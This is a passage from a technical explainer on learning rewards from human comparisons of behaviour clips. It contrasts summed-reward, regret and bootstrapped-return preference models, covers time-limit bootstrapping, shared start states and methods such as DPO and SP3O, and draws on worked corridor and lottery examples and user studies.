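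The same confusion can spoil the next stage, when the agent trains on the fitted reward. Many algorithms estimate the value of a state by *bootstrapping*, which means adding the reward just received to the current estimate for the next state. The target for the estimate $\hat V(s)$ should be

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the episode terminates,}\\ r + \gamma \hat V(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit.}\end{cases}$$

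Pardo and colleagues call it a common mistake to treat a time limit as a termination, which leaves future rewards out of the value target. If a robot earns a reward of 1 for each step it stays upright and $\gamma = 0.99$, standing forever is worth 100. Recording a time-out as a termination sets the target for a good final state to 1. A similar state in the middle of an episode has a target near 100, so the value estimate for such states settles somewhere between 1 and 100.

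In one of their experiments, agents moved through a small grid with one goal worth 50 and another worth 20. Each move subtracted 1 from the reward, and episodes stopped after three steps. An agent that treated the limit as a termination, and could not see how much time was left, always headed for the nearer goal, even without time to reach it. An agent that bootstrapped at the limit learned to head for the more rewarding goal, which is the best policy if time is unlimited. In another experiment, bootstrapping at the limit let an agent controlling a simulated one-legged robot hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time, after training on episodes of only 200 steps.

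Sometimes the time limit is part of the task, and then the agent needs to know how much time remains. When Pardo and colleagues gave the hopping robot this information and scored it over a fixed period, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end, even though it would have fallen immediately afterwards. This works well in a timed race but is useless for a robot that has to keep going, so an engineer has to decide before training starts whether the limit is part of the task.

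One can also run the simulation past the nominal limit until the missing rewards hardly matter. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) does this and calculates how far to go. If no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in size and the simulation runs $n$ extra steps, the part of the return it leaves out is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{n}}{1-\gamma}\,r_{\max}.$$

With rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, it takes 459 extra steps to keep the omitted reward below 1 point. Running those steps is easy in a simulator but often impossible with a physical robot.

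A person can also end an episode early. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) train agents from emergency stops, where a supervisor's only feedback is to halt the agent. A halt shows that the behaviour should not continue, but not what the agent should have done instead. When the supervisor halted a lander only for descending too fast near the ground, an agent trained purely to avoid halts learned to stay away from the ground altogether.

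A clip that stops in the middle of an episode is also truncated. The partial-return model sums the rewards in the clip and leaves out any that would have followed. Bootstrapping corrects the same omission when a time limit cuts off an episode. A rater watching the same clip, however, may well consider where the agent ended up.

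## Regret: judging a segment by its decisions

*Segment regret* measures how much an agent gave up through its own choices, counting what it can still gain or lose after the clip ends. Knox and colleagues proposed it in their 2022 paper as a better description of what people respond to when they compare clips.

In a task whose actions have predictable results, the regret of a segment of length $L$ is

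$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_{t=0}^{L-1} r_t + V^*(s_L)\Big).$$

$V^*(s_0)$ is the most reward the agent could have collected from the state at the start of the clip. The expression in brackets adds the reward it collected during the clip to the most it can still collect from the last state. If the two are equal, the agent lost no reward through its decisions in the clip.

Suppose two agents start at distance 3 in the corridor, where $V^*(3) = -3$, and each takes two steps, for a partial return of −2. The first moves toward the goal and ends at distance 1, so its regret is $-3 - (-2 - 1) = 0$. The second moves away and ends at distance 5, so its regret is $-3 - (-2 - 5) = 4$. It still needs five steps to reach the goal, which makes seven in total, four more than the shortest path.

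The regret preference model puts regret into the usual logistic formula. The order of the two segments switches, because less regret is better:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(\text{regret}(\sigma^2) - \text{regret}(\sigma^1)\right)}}.$$

The two corridor clips differ in regret by 4, so the regret model predicts that a rater picks the walk toward the goal 98% of the time. The partial-return model predicts 50%.

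Summed reward can even favour the worse clip. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car drives straight at the wall, but the clip stops just before the crash, so the reward is zero. In the second, the car starts about to crash but escapes with a scrape, so the reward is negative. The partial-return model predicts a preference for the first clip, while the regret model predicts a preference for the second because the car did the best it could from a bad position.

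If chance affects the results of actions, the formula above confuses bad luck with bad decisions. An agent that does the right thing and is unlucky ends up in a poor state, and its regret comes out positive. The general definition therefore uses the expected result of each action instead of the actual one:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{L-1}\big(V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big) = -\sum_{t=0}^{L-1} A^*(s_t,a_t).$$

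Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Without chance, $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is simply $r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})$, and over two steps the sum becomes

$$\big(V^*(s_0) - r_0 - V^*(s_1)\big) + \big(V^*(s_1) - r_1 - V^*(s_2)\big).$$

The two $V^*(s_1)$ terms cancel, which leaves the first formula. Whether or not the environment involves chance, the general definition gives zero regret to a segment of optimal actions and positive regret to any other segment.

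### Why the labels determine the best behaviour

Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is identifiable for segments of any length, even a single step. Suppose raters follow the model and compare every possible pair of segments of the chosen length infinitely often. The labels then show how often raters prefer each segment to each of the others, and a reward that fits the labels perfectly must reproduce these rates.

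A segment wins more than half of its comparisons with another exactly when its regret is lower, so the win rates rank all segments by regret. Regret is never negative, and only segments made up entirely of optimal actions have zero regret, so these segments form the top group in the ranking. An action is therefore optimal in a state if and only if it occurs there in a top-ranked segment. Two rewards that fit the labels equally well have the same top group, so they agree on the optimal actions in every state.

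The same reasoning fails for summed reward, because the clips with the highest sums may contain poor decisions, as the car's drive toward the wall does.

The proof uses only the ranking, so it holds whether raters never make a mistake or contradict themselves at the rates the logistic formula predicts. If a constant shift changes which actions are optimal, it also changes the top group, so the labels can rule it out.

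The guarantee assumes an unlimited supply of labels, so it doesn't show how many are enough in practice. It also assumes that raters judge by regret. Even then, the learned reward is only guaranteed to produce the best behaviour, not to match the original reward, since different rewards can have the same optimal policies.

### Buying a lottery ticket

Knox and colleagues use a small gamble to show how summed reward fails when chance is involved. The agent chooses once between a safe action that earns 0 and a risky one that wins a prize half the time and loses 10 points otherwise. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is more than 10 points.

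Only three clips are possible: a win, a loss and the safe result. A rater who judges by summed reward and never makes a mistake ranks the win first, the safe result second and the loss last. The ranking is the same for a prize of 11, where the agent should gamble, and a prize of 9, where it shouldn't. More labels don't help, because they never show how large the prize is compared with the loss.

If the rater makes mistakes at the rates the logistic formula predicts, we can infer the size of the prize from those rates, but only barely. The rater prefers the safe clip to the winning one about once in 60,000 comparisons when the prize is 11, and about once in 8,100 when it is 9.

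A rater who judges by regret gives different labels in the two cases. With a prize of 11, gambling is worth 0.5 points on average. The winning and losing clips both show the right decision and have zero regret, while the safe clip has a regret of 0.5. The rater is indifferent between the winning and losing clips and prefers either to the safe one. With a prize of 9, gambling is worth −0.5 on average, and the rater prefers the safe clip to both of the others.

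Knox and colleagues tested this in small random grid worlds in which some squares held a gamble. A computer labelled 3,000 comparisons for each world. The regret model led to near-optimal policies in every world. With a prize of 1,000 and a loss of 50, the partial-return model failed in all ten worlds, with or without noise in the labels. With a prize of 100 and a loss of 1,000, it failed in all ten worlds when the labels had no noise but succeeded in all ten when they did. It did not fail with two other gambles.

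The result depends on raters judging clips of a winning ticket and a losing ticket as equally good because the decision to buy was the same. Some raters will instead judge by how things turned out, which is closer to the first regret formula, since that formula uses the state the agent actually reached. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* treats that formula, with its sign reversed, as a separate preference model called *change in expected return*. In the lottery, this model ranks the three clips by outcome, as summed reward does, so it has the same weakness.

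### The delivery study

To see how people choose, Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They learned the rules of the delivery game on practice maps, one or two rules per map, such as the extra fuel cost of brick squares or the dollar earned for a coin. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips from a single ten-by-ten map.

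The researchers designed the game so that bad driving would be easy to spot but the best route would be hard to work out from most squares. This partly conflicts with the regret model, which assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour.

They discarded the answers of 58 people who did poorly on a comprehension test and of 35 others who at some point preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. That left 50 people and 1,812 choices. Both preference models predict that people will avoid the sheep, so the second filter probably didn't favour either model. But the results come from people who understood the game and its prices, and raters in many real projects can't be expected to understand their task that well.

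When each model was given the true reward and only its scale was fitted, the average loss on held-out choices was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical (geometric mean) probabilities of 54%, 56% and 50%, respectively, for the answer a person actually gave. The differences are small, partly because no model can score better than 0.69 on a pair that the rater called equal. A more flexible model, which weighs the start value, partial return and end value separately, reached a loss of 0.55. Regret therefore describes the choices better than partial return does, but it leaves a good deal unexplained.

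A separate test supports the same conclusion more directly. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to favour the clip in which the van's position had improved more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. This means they were responding to something that summed reward leaves out. It is less clear how much this matters for ordinary clips, because the researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree.

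Learning a reward with the regret model takes more computation. Whenever the fitted reward changes, the optimal values change too, and in principle the computer has to solve the task again before it can calculate regrets. Knox and colleagues used a shortcut based on *successor features*. Their reward was a weighted sum of six features, such as brick squares and coins. They calculated in advance how much of each feature about 70 driving policies would accumulate from each square. To value a policy under a new reward, the computer only has to multiply these totals by the new weights and add them up. The highest value among the policies is then used as an estimate of the optimal value.

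This estimate is too low if none of the stored policies suits the new reward. The researchers also removed any policy that was optimal under the true reward, so that the stored set didn't already contain the answer. Even with the shortcut, fitting was slower than with partial return, and the loss fluctuated so much that they kept the best reward found during training instead of the last one. For a robot with a neural network as its reward, choosing the features and the stored policies would be a research problem in itself.

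The researchers first compared the two models using computer-generated labels on 100 random delivery maps. Each model learned from labels that followed its own assumptions. With 30 comparisons per map, the regret model led to near-optimal driving on 83 maps and the partial-return model on 73. With 3,000 comparisons, the regret model did so on 96 maps and the partial-return model on 91.

They then split the human choices into groups of different sizes and learned a reward from each group. With about 180 choices or more, both models always produced near-optimal driving, but the regret model's policies usually earned slightly more. With between 18 and 91 choices, the regret model reached near-optimal driving more often. The difference in earnings was statistically significant at every group size they tested except the smallest.

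The advantage was less consistent when they tried the learned rewards on 100 other maps with the same prices. At some group sizes the partial-return rewards failed about twice as often as the regret rewards, and at others the two models did about equally well. For this game, then, the regret model mainly reduces the number of labels needed. The simpler partial-return model also works if it has enough labels and the early-ending clips it needs.

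### Raters with mistaken beliefs

A rater can judge decisions well only if they know which decisions are good. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less likely when people have less expertise. In a simple delivery game, people can see from the map roughly where the van should go. They may have no idea how a robot with an unfamiliar body should move, and engineers often want a learning agent because people don't know the best way to do a task.

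Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, show how a rater's mistaken belief can end up in the learned reward. In their example, a robot should reach a treasure as quickly as possible, but the rater may wrongly believe that a robot leaving the grid on the left comes back on the right.

For example, suppose the treasure is on square 7 of a row of seven squares, and each step earns a reward of −1. The robot starts on square 2. In clip A it takes one step left, to square 1, and in clip B it takes two steps right, to square 4. A rater who knows the row has a dead end on the left expects six more steps after clip A and three after clip B, for totals of −7 and −5, and prefers B. A rater who thinks the row wraps around expects only one more step after clip A, for a total of −2, and prefers A.

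Both raters want the same thing. But suppose a computer that knows the true layout fits a reward to the second rater's choices under the regret model. To make stepping left a good decision, it puts a large reward at the left end of the row. An agent trained on this reward goes to the dead end instead of the treasure.

Marklund and Van Roy's alternative is the *bootstrapped return*, which scores a segment by

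$$\sum_{t=0}^{L-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_L).$$

$V$ is the rater's estimate of what will follow the last state, and it may be wrong. The computer fits $r$ and $V$ together, as two separate functions, and then trains the agent on $r$ alone. The second rater's high opinion of square 1 goes into $V$, so it doesn't distort the reward used to train the agent.

Comparisons can separate the reward from $V$ because $V$ depends only on where a clip ends. If two clips end in the same state, $V$ cancels and the choice depends only on the rewards along the way. Once these rewards are known, comparing clips that end in different states reveals $V$. In chess, for example, a player may prefer almost any clip in which the opponent loses their queen. The fitted $V$ can absorb this preference, so the learned reward can still be for winning alone. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends (2025)* uses the same formula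 and describes the last term as anticipated reward, as opposed to the reward already received.

Marklund and Van Roy support the model with a theorem. It assumes that some reward function expresses what the person wants from an endless future, and that they prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. It also assumes that the clip's effects eventually wear off in the imagined future. Under these assumptions, some pair of functions $r$ and $V$ accounts for all the person's choices between clips, and the $r$ in any such pair expresses what they want, however wrong their picture of the future is.

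They then simulated two raters in a five-by-five grid. Both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner and stay there, but one believed the robot could pass through the outer walls and come out on the other side. The fitting procedure recovered the same reward from both. It took about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to a tenth of the reward's range, whereas Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 for an entire Atari game. The comparison is a little unfair because the simulation learned each square separately and left out all pairs that ended in the same square. Learning was faster with pairs that ended in the same square, especially when the rater's expectations about the future were large compared with the rewards.

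Bootstrapped return doesn't solve the problem of the constant shift. The shift cancels between equally long segments, as it does for summed reward, because $V$ can stay the same. In the regret model, by contrast, the state values must be optimal for the fitted reward, so they change when the reward does. Marklund and Van Roy study behaviour that never ends, where the constant makes no difference. The constant would matter in the corridor, so an engineer would still need clips of different lengths or one of the other remedies.

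For such endless tasks, they work out which combinations of rater and learning method recover what the rater wants, given unlimited data and a computer that knows how the environment really works:

| How the rater chooses | Learning by summed reward | Learning by regret | Learning by bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | yes | no | yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | yes | yes | yes |
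| Regret, with wrong beliefs | no | no | no |
| Bootstrapped return | no | no | yes |

Bootstrapped return does well with raters who judge by summed reward because the fit can set $V$ to zero everywhere. Regret has no such setting and can fail with these raters, as in an example from Marklund and Van Roy. An agent is in a good state, where staying gives a tiny negative reward and leaving gives zero. Leaving takes it to a bad state, where every step gives a reward of −1. A rater who only adds up rewards and sees one-step clips prefers leaving to staying. Under the regret model, this preference implies that leaving is the better decision, so the agent leaves.

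In computer-labelled delivery maps, Knox and colleagues also found that assuming regret when the labels were based on summed reward gave worse results than assuming summed reward when the labels were based on regret. The regret model is therefore a riskier choice if one doesn't know how the raters judge.

### Expecting the agent to carry on as before

Assmus and colleagues make a weaker demand on the rater. In the preference model behind their SP3O algorithm, the rater doesn't need to know the best policy and only has to guess how the agent on screen will do if it carries on in the same way. The score of a segment is

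$$\sum_{t=0}^{L-2}\gamma^t r_t + \gamma^{L-1}\hat Q(s_{L-1},a_{L-1}),$$

where $\hat Q$ is the rater's estimate of all the reward from the clip's last step onwards under the agent's current policy. The estimate may be off by up to some fixed amount.

Suppose the agent in the corridor is clumsy and steps toward the goal three times out of four and away from it otherwise. It gains half a square per step on average, so it needs about $2d$ steps from distance $d$. Consider again the two clips that start at distance 3, without discounting. After two steps toward the goal, the agent is at distance 1 and has an expected total of $-2-2=-4$. After two steps away, it is at distance 5 and has an expected total of $-2-10=-12$. The difference is 8, twice the difference in regret, because this agent needs two steps on average, instead of one, to make up each lost square.

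This seems a natural way to watch a clip, and it requires less of the rater than regret does. But a clip of a few seconds may not show enough of the agent's behavior to predict what it will do next. The right label also depends on how good the agent is at the time. If the agent later learns to walk straight to the goal, the same two clips differ by only 4. SP3O handles this by collecting new comparisons as the policy changes, which requires many labels.

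Neither Marklund and Van Roy nor Assmus and colleagues tested their model on people's choices. The closest evidence comes from the delivery study, where Knox and colleagues also tried a model that adds the optimal value of the last state to the partial return and leaves out the value of the first. This model is bootstrapped return for a rater whose expectations are correct. The regret model did at least as well at every group size. This favours regret, but the participants had just learned the rules of the game, so they had little opportunity to hold the mistaken beliefs that bootstrapped return is meant to handle.

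### Can raters learn to judge differently?

Researchers can try to get people to judge segments the way a preference model assumes, rather than look for the model that best describes people. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* reports experiments with this approach in the delivery game. All participants learned the same prices, so any change in their choices should come from how they used the prices, not from what they wanted.

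The simplest intervention showed a number beside each clip, either its partial return or its regret. The researchers didn't tell participants to use it. Another intervention taught people to calculate one of the two numbers and let them practise with feedback. In a harder version, people learned the method in the delivery game and then rated clips from a space game with a different look and different rewards. The last intervention changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

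| Intervention | People per group | Choices moved toward summed reward | Choices moved toward regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the number | 39 to 43 | yes | yes |
| Teach the calculation | 10 | yes | yes |
| Teach it, then switch games | 10 | yes | no |
| Change the question | 9 | slightly | no clear effect |

Showing raters the number works, but an engineer who could calculate it would already have the reward and wouldn't need raters. The other interventions are usable in practice.

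People taught to judge segments by summed reward made choices that fitted the partial-return model better than the control group's did, but the rewards learned from those choices with that model led to near-optimal driving less often. The researchers attribute this to the model's lack of identifiability. A closer fit between raters and model therefore doesn't help if we can't use the model to identify what the agent should do. Teaching people to judge by regret improved both the fit and the driving.

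When people moved to the space game, training in regret no longer measurably affected their choices. The researchers suspect fatigue, since regret is harder to calculate than a sum and people in this group reported more trouble concentrating and following the method. There was also less room for improvement, because even the control group's choices fitted the regret model better than the choices of people trained in summed reward fitted the partial-return model. People may find it easy to judge decisions when they don't have to calculate regret.

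A further experiment tested whether people judge luck or decisions. The researchers added tunnels to the delivery map that sent the van to a random other tunnel. Entering one was a good gamble far from the destination and a bad one close to it. There were three groups of 10 people. One saw the question about decision-making, one saw "Which path do you prefer to start with?", and one was a control group. The researchers hoped the second question would direct attention to where the van ended up. Both questions made people's choices fit the intended model slightly better than the control group's did, but neither difference was statistically significant. The second question also moved people significantly toward regret, which the researchers hadn't intended. The wording of a question can evidently change how people treat luck, but it is hard to predict how.

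Most of these groups were small. The statistical tests treated each choice as a separate observation, but around 500 choices in a group might come from only 10 people, and each person's answers tend to resemble one another. The evidence is therefore weaker than the significance levels suggest, especially for the changes in wording. The researchers judged the improvements in driving by comparing curves on a graph, without a formal test.

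*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* suggests that one could also deliberately collect both kinds of judgement. People's judgements of outcomes would show that winning the lottery is better than losing it, while their judgements of decisions would show whether buying the ticket was a good idea. A learner with both sets of labels would have information that neither set contains alone.

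## Segments that begin in different states

Regret measures an agent against the best it could have done from its starting point. If two agents start in different places, a rater who judges by regret has to allow for any head start. When actions have predictable results, the difference in regret between two segments has three parts:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma^2)-\text{regret}(\sigma^1) = \big[R(\sigma^1)-R(\sigma^2)\big] + \big[V^*(s^1_L)-V^*(s^2_L)\big] - \big[V^*(s^1_0)-V^*(s^2_0)\big].$$

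The three brackets are the differences between the segments in summed reward, in the value of their last states and in the value of their starting states. If both segments start in the same state, the third bracket is zero, and the rater only has to compare what the agents did and where it led. The partial-return model keeps only the first bracket.

### Four cases in the corridor

In each row of the table below, a direct agent walks straight toward the goal, while a dawdler stands still for two steps and otherwise does the same. All segments are four steps long, and an agent that arrives early spends the remaining steps in the absorbing state, where the reward is zero. Each percentage is the predicted chance that a rater picks the direct agent.

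| Starts | Segments end | Direct agent | Dawdler | Summed reward | Summed reward plus end value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | mid-episode | 6 to 2 | 6 to 4 | 50% | 88% | 88% |
| different | mid-episode | 9 to 5 | 3 to 1 | 50% | 2% | 88% |
| same | at the goal | 2 to 0 in 2 steps | 2 to 0 in 4 steps | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| different | at the goal | 4 to 0 in 4 steps | 1 to 0 in 3 steps | 27% | 27% | 88% |

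The dawdler always wastes two steps, so regret gives the same prediction in every row. The other two measures depend on the starts and endings.

Summed reward matches regret only when the agents start in the same state and both reach the goal. The end values are then both zero and the start values cancel, which leaves only the difference in summed reward. Knox and colleagues found that the two models coincide in this special case. If both agents start at distance 4 but only the direct one arrives within four steps, both have a summed reward of −4, and the partial-return model again gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. The results of actions also have to be predictable. The winning and losing lottery clips share a start and both end the episode, but they differ in summed reward and not in regret.

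The models can also make the same prediction in the middle of an episode, for example if two segments share both their first and their last state. If they share only the first, the worse segment can still have the higher summed reward. Suppose a coin worth 1 point, which the agent can collect once, lies at distance 6. From distance 5, one agent takes two steps toward the goal, for a total of −2. Another steps back for the coin and returns, for a total of −1. The partial-return model predicts a 73% preference for the second segment, although it ends five steps from the goal and the first ends only three steps away. The regret model predicts a 73% preference for the first, because the detour lost two points for the extra steps and gained only one from the coin.

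Different starting states add another error, because the fitted reward can attribute to an agent's actions a preference that was due to its position. Suppose a rater likes to see an agent near the goal and, in the second row, picks the dawdler that got from 3 to 1. Both agents took four steps at −1 each, so their true total rewards are equal. To make the rater's choice more likely, the fitting procedure raises the reward of everything the dawdler did, including standing still, and lowers the reward of the direct agent's steps, even though the direct agent ended farther from the goal only because it started farther away. If both had started in the same state, the rater's preference for nearness would have favoured the direct agent.

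If raters judge by summed reward, the partial-return model describes them correctly in all four rows, so this problem doesn't arise. In the simulated delivery maps, a computer labelled the comparisons by summed reward. Segments started on random squares, and the model still usually led to near-optimal driving.

### Shaping and the start state

A change of reward that has no effect on the best policy can still change how complete episodes from different starts rank. *Potential-based shaping* gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward of each step. Without discounting, and with a potential of zero at the end, the additions over an episode sum to

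$$\sum_{t}\big(\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

The terms between the first state and the last cancel. The sum depends only on where the episode started, so no policy can increase it.

In the corridor, setting $\Phi(d) = -2d$ adds 2 points for each step toward the goal and subtracts 2 for each step away from it. In the table's last row, the summed rewards change from −4 and −3 to 4 and −1, so the direct agent now ranks first. In the row where both agents start at distance 2 and reach the goal, the sums change from −2 and −4 to 2 and 0, and the difference stays at 2.

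*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) uses a measure of how well a reward function's ranking of behaviour agrees with a person's. Shaping leaves the measure unchanged only if all the recordings begin in the same state. For the user study, the researchers therefore chose 12 recordings of an agent in a grid, all with the same start square and the same food and water locations.

### How much people allow for the start

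The delivery study provides an estimate of how far people correct for a head start. It comes from the more flexible model that Knox and colleagues fitted, which has a separate weight for each part of regret. They used the true rewards and optimal values, and averaged the weights over ten fits to different portions of the data. Scaled so that partial return has a weight of 1, the results are:

| | Start value | Partial return | End value |
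|---|---|---|---|
| Partial-return model | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Regret model | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted to people's choices | −0.53 | 1.0 | 0.94 |

People gave the van's final position almost as much weight as the reward in the clip. They also considered its starting position, but gave it only about half the weight it has in the regret model. Overall, their weights were much closer to those in the regret model than to those in the partial return model.

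Applying the fitted weights to the corridor shows what half an allowance means. Before scaling, the weights are −0.18, 0.34 and 0.32. When the agents start together, they predict that people pick the direct agent 65% of the time if the clips stop mid-episode and 66% if both agents reach the goal. When the dawdler has a head start, the predictions fall to 45% and 55%. A rater with full regret weights and about the same amount of noise would pick the direct agent 66% of the time in all four cases. This is only an illustration, since people may weigh things differently outside the delivery game, but it suggests that a head start can hide a bad decision almost completely.

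Neither preference model matches the half-weight on the start state's value. The regret model corrects too much for the start, and the partial-return model doesn't correct for it at all. If both segments start in the same state, their start values don't differ, so this weight no longer matters. The remaining weights are 1.0 and 0.94, nearly what the regret model assumes. The partial-return model still leaves out the end value, so it gains less from a shared start.

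An average of −0.53 could mean that everyone makes about half the correction, or that some people make all of it and others none. Difficulty judging how good a square is seems a less likely explanation, because it should have reduced the weight on the end value too. The clip may draw attention to where the van finishes. Knox and colleagues thought it plausible that people ignore the start value.

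The rank correlations from the previous section can't show whether the van's starting position influenced people's choices. They relate those choices to the change in the van's position, which is the end value minus the start value, so people who looked only at where the van finished could have produced the same correlation. They also cover only pairs whose partial returns differed by −1 or −2, the two values with enough varied data. Only the fitted weights provide evidence about the start.

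For the first round of comparisons, Knox and colleagues listed every three-step segment on the map and paired them all, which gave nearly 30 million pairs. They then sorted the pairs by whether the segments shared a start and whether they terminated, much like the four rows of the corridor table, and drew at most 20 pairs of each kind at each combination of reward and value differences. They reported only pooled results, but the choices are public, so someone could fit the weights separately for shared and different starts.

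*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* used both pairs of segments that started in different states and pairs that started in the same state, but not to test either arrangement. The starting states differed in the main round of the experiment that displayed each segment's partial return or regret, and matched in the experiments that taught people a calculation or reworded the question. The researchers also changed the recruitment website, the standard wording of the question and the comprehension test between these experiments, so comparing the results wouldn't isolate the effect of the starting states.

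A shared start simplified the teaching. Raters who saw regret on the screen got three figures: the best possible score from the start, the best possible score given the van's moves, and the difference between them. Raters who learned to calculate regret themselves could ignore the first figure. For each clip, they added the score so far to the largest gain still available, then chose the clip with the higher total.

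### Arranging a shared start

In a simulator, an engineer can save a state, let the agent act from it, then restore it and let the agent act again. The two recordings form a pair with identical starts. The engineer has to choose which states to branch from. Each pair also needs new simulation, because existing recordings of a robot with many joints hardly ever pass through exactly the same state. In a small grid, recordings pass through the same squares so often that software can find matching starts without restoring saved states.

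Outside a simulator, a delivery van can return to the same street corner, but the traffic will have changed, so a second segment recorded there begins in a different state. This is one reason Assmus and colleagues wanted a method that accepts any pair of segments.

Under the regret model, labels are still guaranteed to identify the best behaviour when both segments in every comparison start in the same state, provided the engineer collects such comparisons from every state where the agent has to choose an action. The proof ranks all segments together, but it also works for one start state at a time, because every state has some segment with zero regret.

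An interface can also have people compare the options available in a single state, without playing out both. In *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (2025), a learner shows a person two options in its current state and observes which one they prefer. For example, a recommendation service might show someone two items, and the pair can affect what that person wants to see next. The service then continues from the resulting state, so it never has to return to an earlier one. But these choices provide different information from comparisons of recorded behaviour, and neither kind reduces directly to the other.

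### Methods that skip the reward model

Some algorithms adjust the policy directly from people's choices, without first fitting a reward. Several of them require the compared segments to start in the same state. Assmus and colleagues name two, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO) and *pairwise proximal policy optimisation* (P3O), which compare complete runs from the same state. Both were designed for tasks with a single decision, and they extend to longer tasks only when actions have predictable results.

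DPO expresses a run's reward through the probabilities that the policy and an older reference policy assign to the run's actions, plus a term that depends only on the starting state. This term is usually impractical to compute, but it cancels when the two runs being compared start in the same state. Two answers to one prompt always do, so this requirement causes little trouble in training language models.

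Comparing shorter segments doesn't by itself remove the requirement that they start in the same state. Assmus and colleagues cite segment-based methods from 2012, 2024 and 2026 that still require this. One is Step-DPO, which compares individual steps in a chain of reasoning.

SP3O instead cuts each recording into consecutive segments of equal length and draws both members of a pair at random from the same pool. In the theoretical version, earlier segments are more likely to be drawn, in line with the discount factor. With 20-step segments and $\gamma = 0.99$, the second segment of a recording is 82% as likely to be drawn as the first. For simplicity, the robot simulations draw all segments with equal probability.

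The algorithm estimates how much better one segment is than the other, then makes the actions in the better segment more likely in proportion to that difference. A better starting state distorts individual estimates, but the distortion averages out over many random pairs. Suppose an agent at distance 2 sometimes steps toward the goal and sometimes stands still. Its starting position raises its score by the same amount in both cases, so on average only the effect of the action remains. Assmus and colleagues prove that the average adjustment points in the same direction as one based on the full task's reward, provided the segments come from the current policy and the score differences are accurate.

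This averaging requires the size of each difference, but a single choice gives only its direction. SP3O therefore collects several judgements of each pair and estimates the size of the difference from the share that favour each segment. In the robot simulations, a computer supplied 50 judgements per pair.

A large head start can make even 50 answers uninformative. If raters add up the reward so far and the best that can follow, they will pick an agent that starts at distance 2 over a faultless one that starts at distance 12 more than 99.9% of the time, whether or not the closer agent wastes two steps. The answers will almost always be unanimous in both cases, so nobody can tell from them whether the closer agent wasted steps. In two of their three robot tasks, Assmus and colleagues avoided such extremes by dividing the score differences by ten before generating the answers. An engineer can't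 adjust human raters in this way, but could avoid pairs where one agent has a very large head start.

Segments from different points in an episode also leave different amounts of time to collect further reward. If a robot earns a point for every step it moves well, a segment early in a 1,000-step run has far more reward ahead of it than one near the end. For their simulated raters, Assmus and colleagues counted future reward over the same number of steps for both segments, stopping when the episode of the later one ran out of time.

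## When judgements of decisions are used as reward

Suppose raters judge decisions, but the engineer uses standard software, which assumes they judge by summed reward. The software fits a function that assigns a number to each action in each state, so that its sums over segments predict the raters' choices through the usual logistic formula.

The function that best fits the comparisons is the reward if raters judge by summed reward, but the optimal advantage if they judge by regret, because a segment's regret is the negated sum of its optimal advantages. The code, the network and the loss are the same in both cases. Knox and colleagues (2023) point out that when raters judge by regret, the software learns an approximation of the optimal advantage and passes it to a reinforcement learning algorithm as if it were a reward.

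In the corridor, every action has a true reward of −1. If raters judge by regret, the reward learned from their labels would instead be 0 for stepping toward the goal, −1 for standing still and −2 for stepping away.

### Why the exact advantage does no harm

This mistake would be harmless if the software learned the advantage exactly. No advantage is above zero, so an agent that treats advantages as rewards can never collect a positive total. Every state also has at least one action with an advantage of exactly zero, so by always choosing such actions the agent can collect zero. The best possible total from any state is therefore zero, and the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

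$$Q(s,a) = A^*(s,a) + \gamma \cdot 0 = A^*(s,a).$$

The agent does best to take the action with the highest advantage, which is also the optimal action under the true reward.

The discount factor $\gamma$ multiplies zero in this equation, so it has no effect on the best policy. This removes a difficulty with one-step segments. The summed reward of a single step is the same for any $\gamma$, so if raters judge by summed reward, we can't infer from their labels for such segments which discount factor they have in mind. That factor can change which decision is best, since 2 points ten steps from now are worth more than 1 point immediately only if $\gamma$ is above 0.933. If raters judge by regret, each advantage already reflects how they value future rewards.

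The advantage is also easier to learn from. It equals the true reward after potential-based shaping, with each state's optimal value as its potential. For a step toward the goal, the shaped reward is $-1 - (d-1) + d = 0$. The advantage for each step already shows whether it was the best one, whereas an agent trained on the true reward has to discover that some steps lead to the goal sooner than others.

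Knox and colleagues tested this in 100 small grid worlds using Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action by trial and error. They learned an advantage function for each world from 100,000 error-free labels based on regret. Q-learning needed less experience when the reward was the exact or learned advantage than when it was the true reward. Some of this gain may come from the setup, because the researchers tuned the algorithm's settings on learned advantages and started its value estimates at zero, which is already correct for the best action under the exact advantage.

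### How errors bring back the bias

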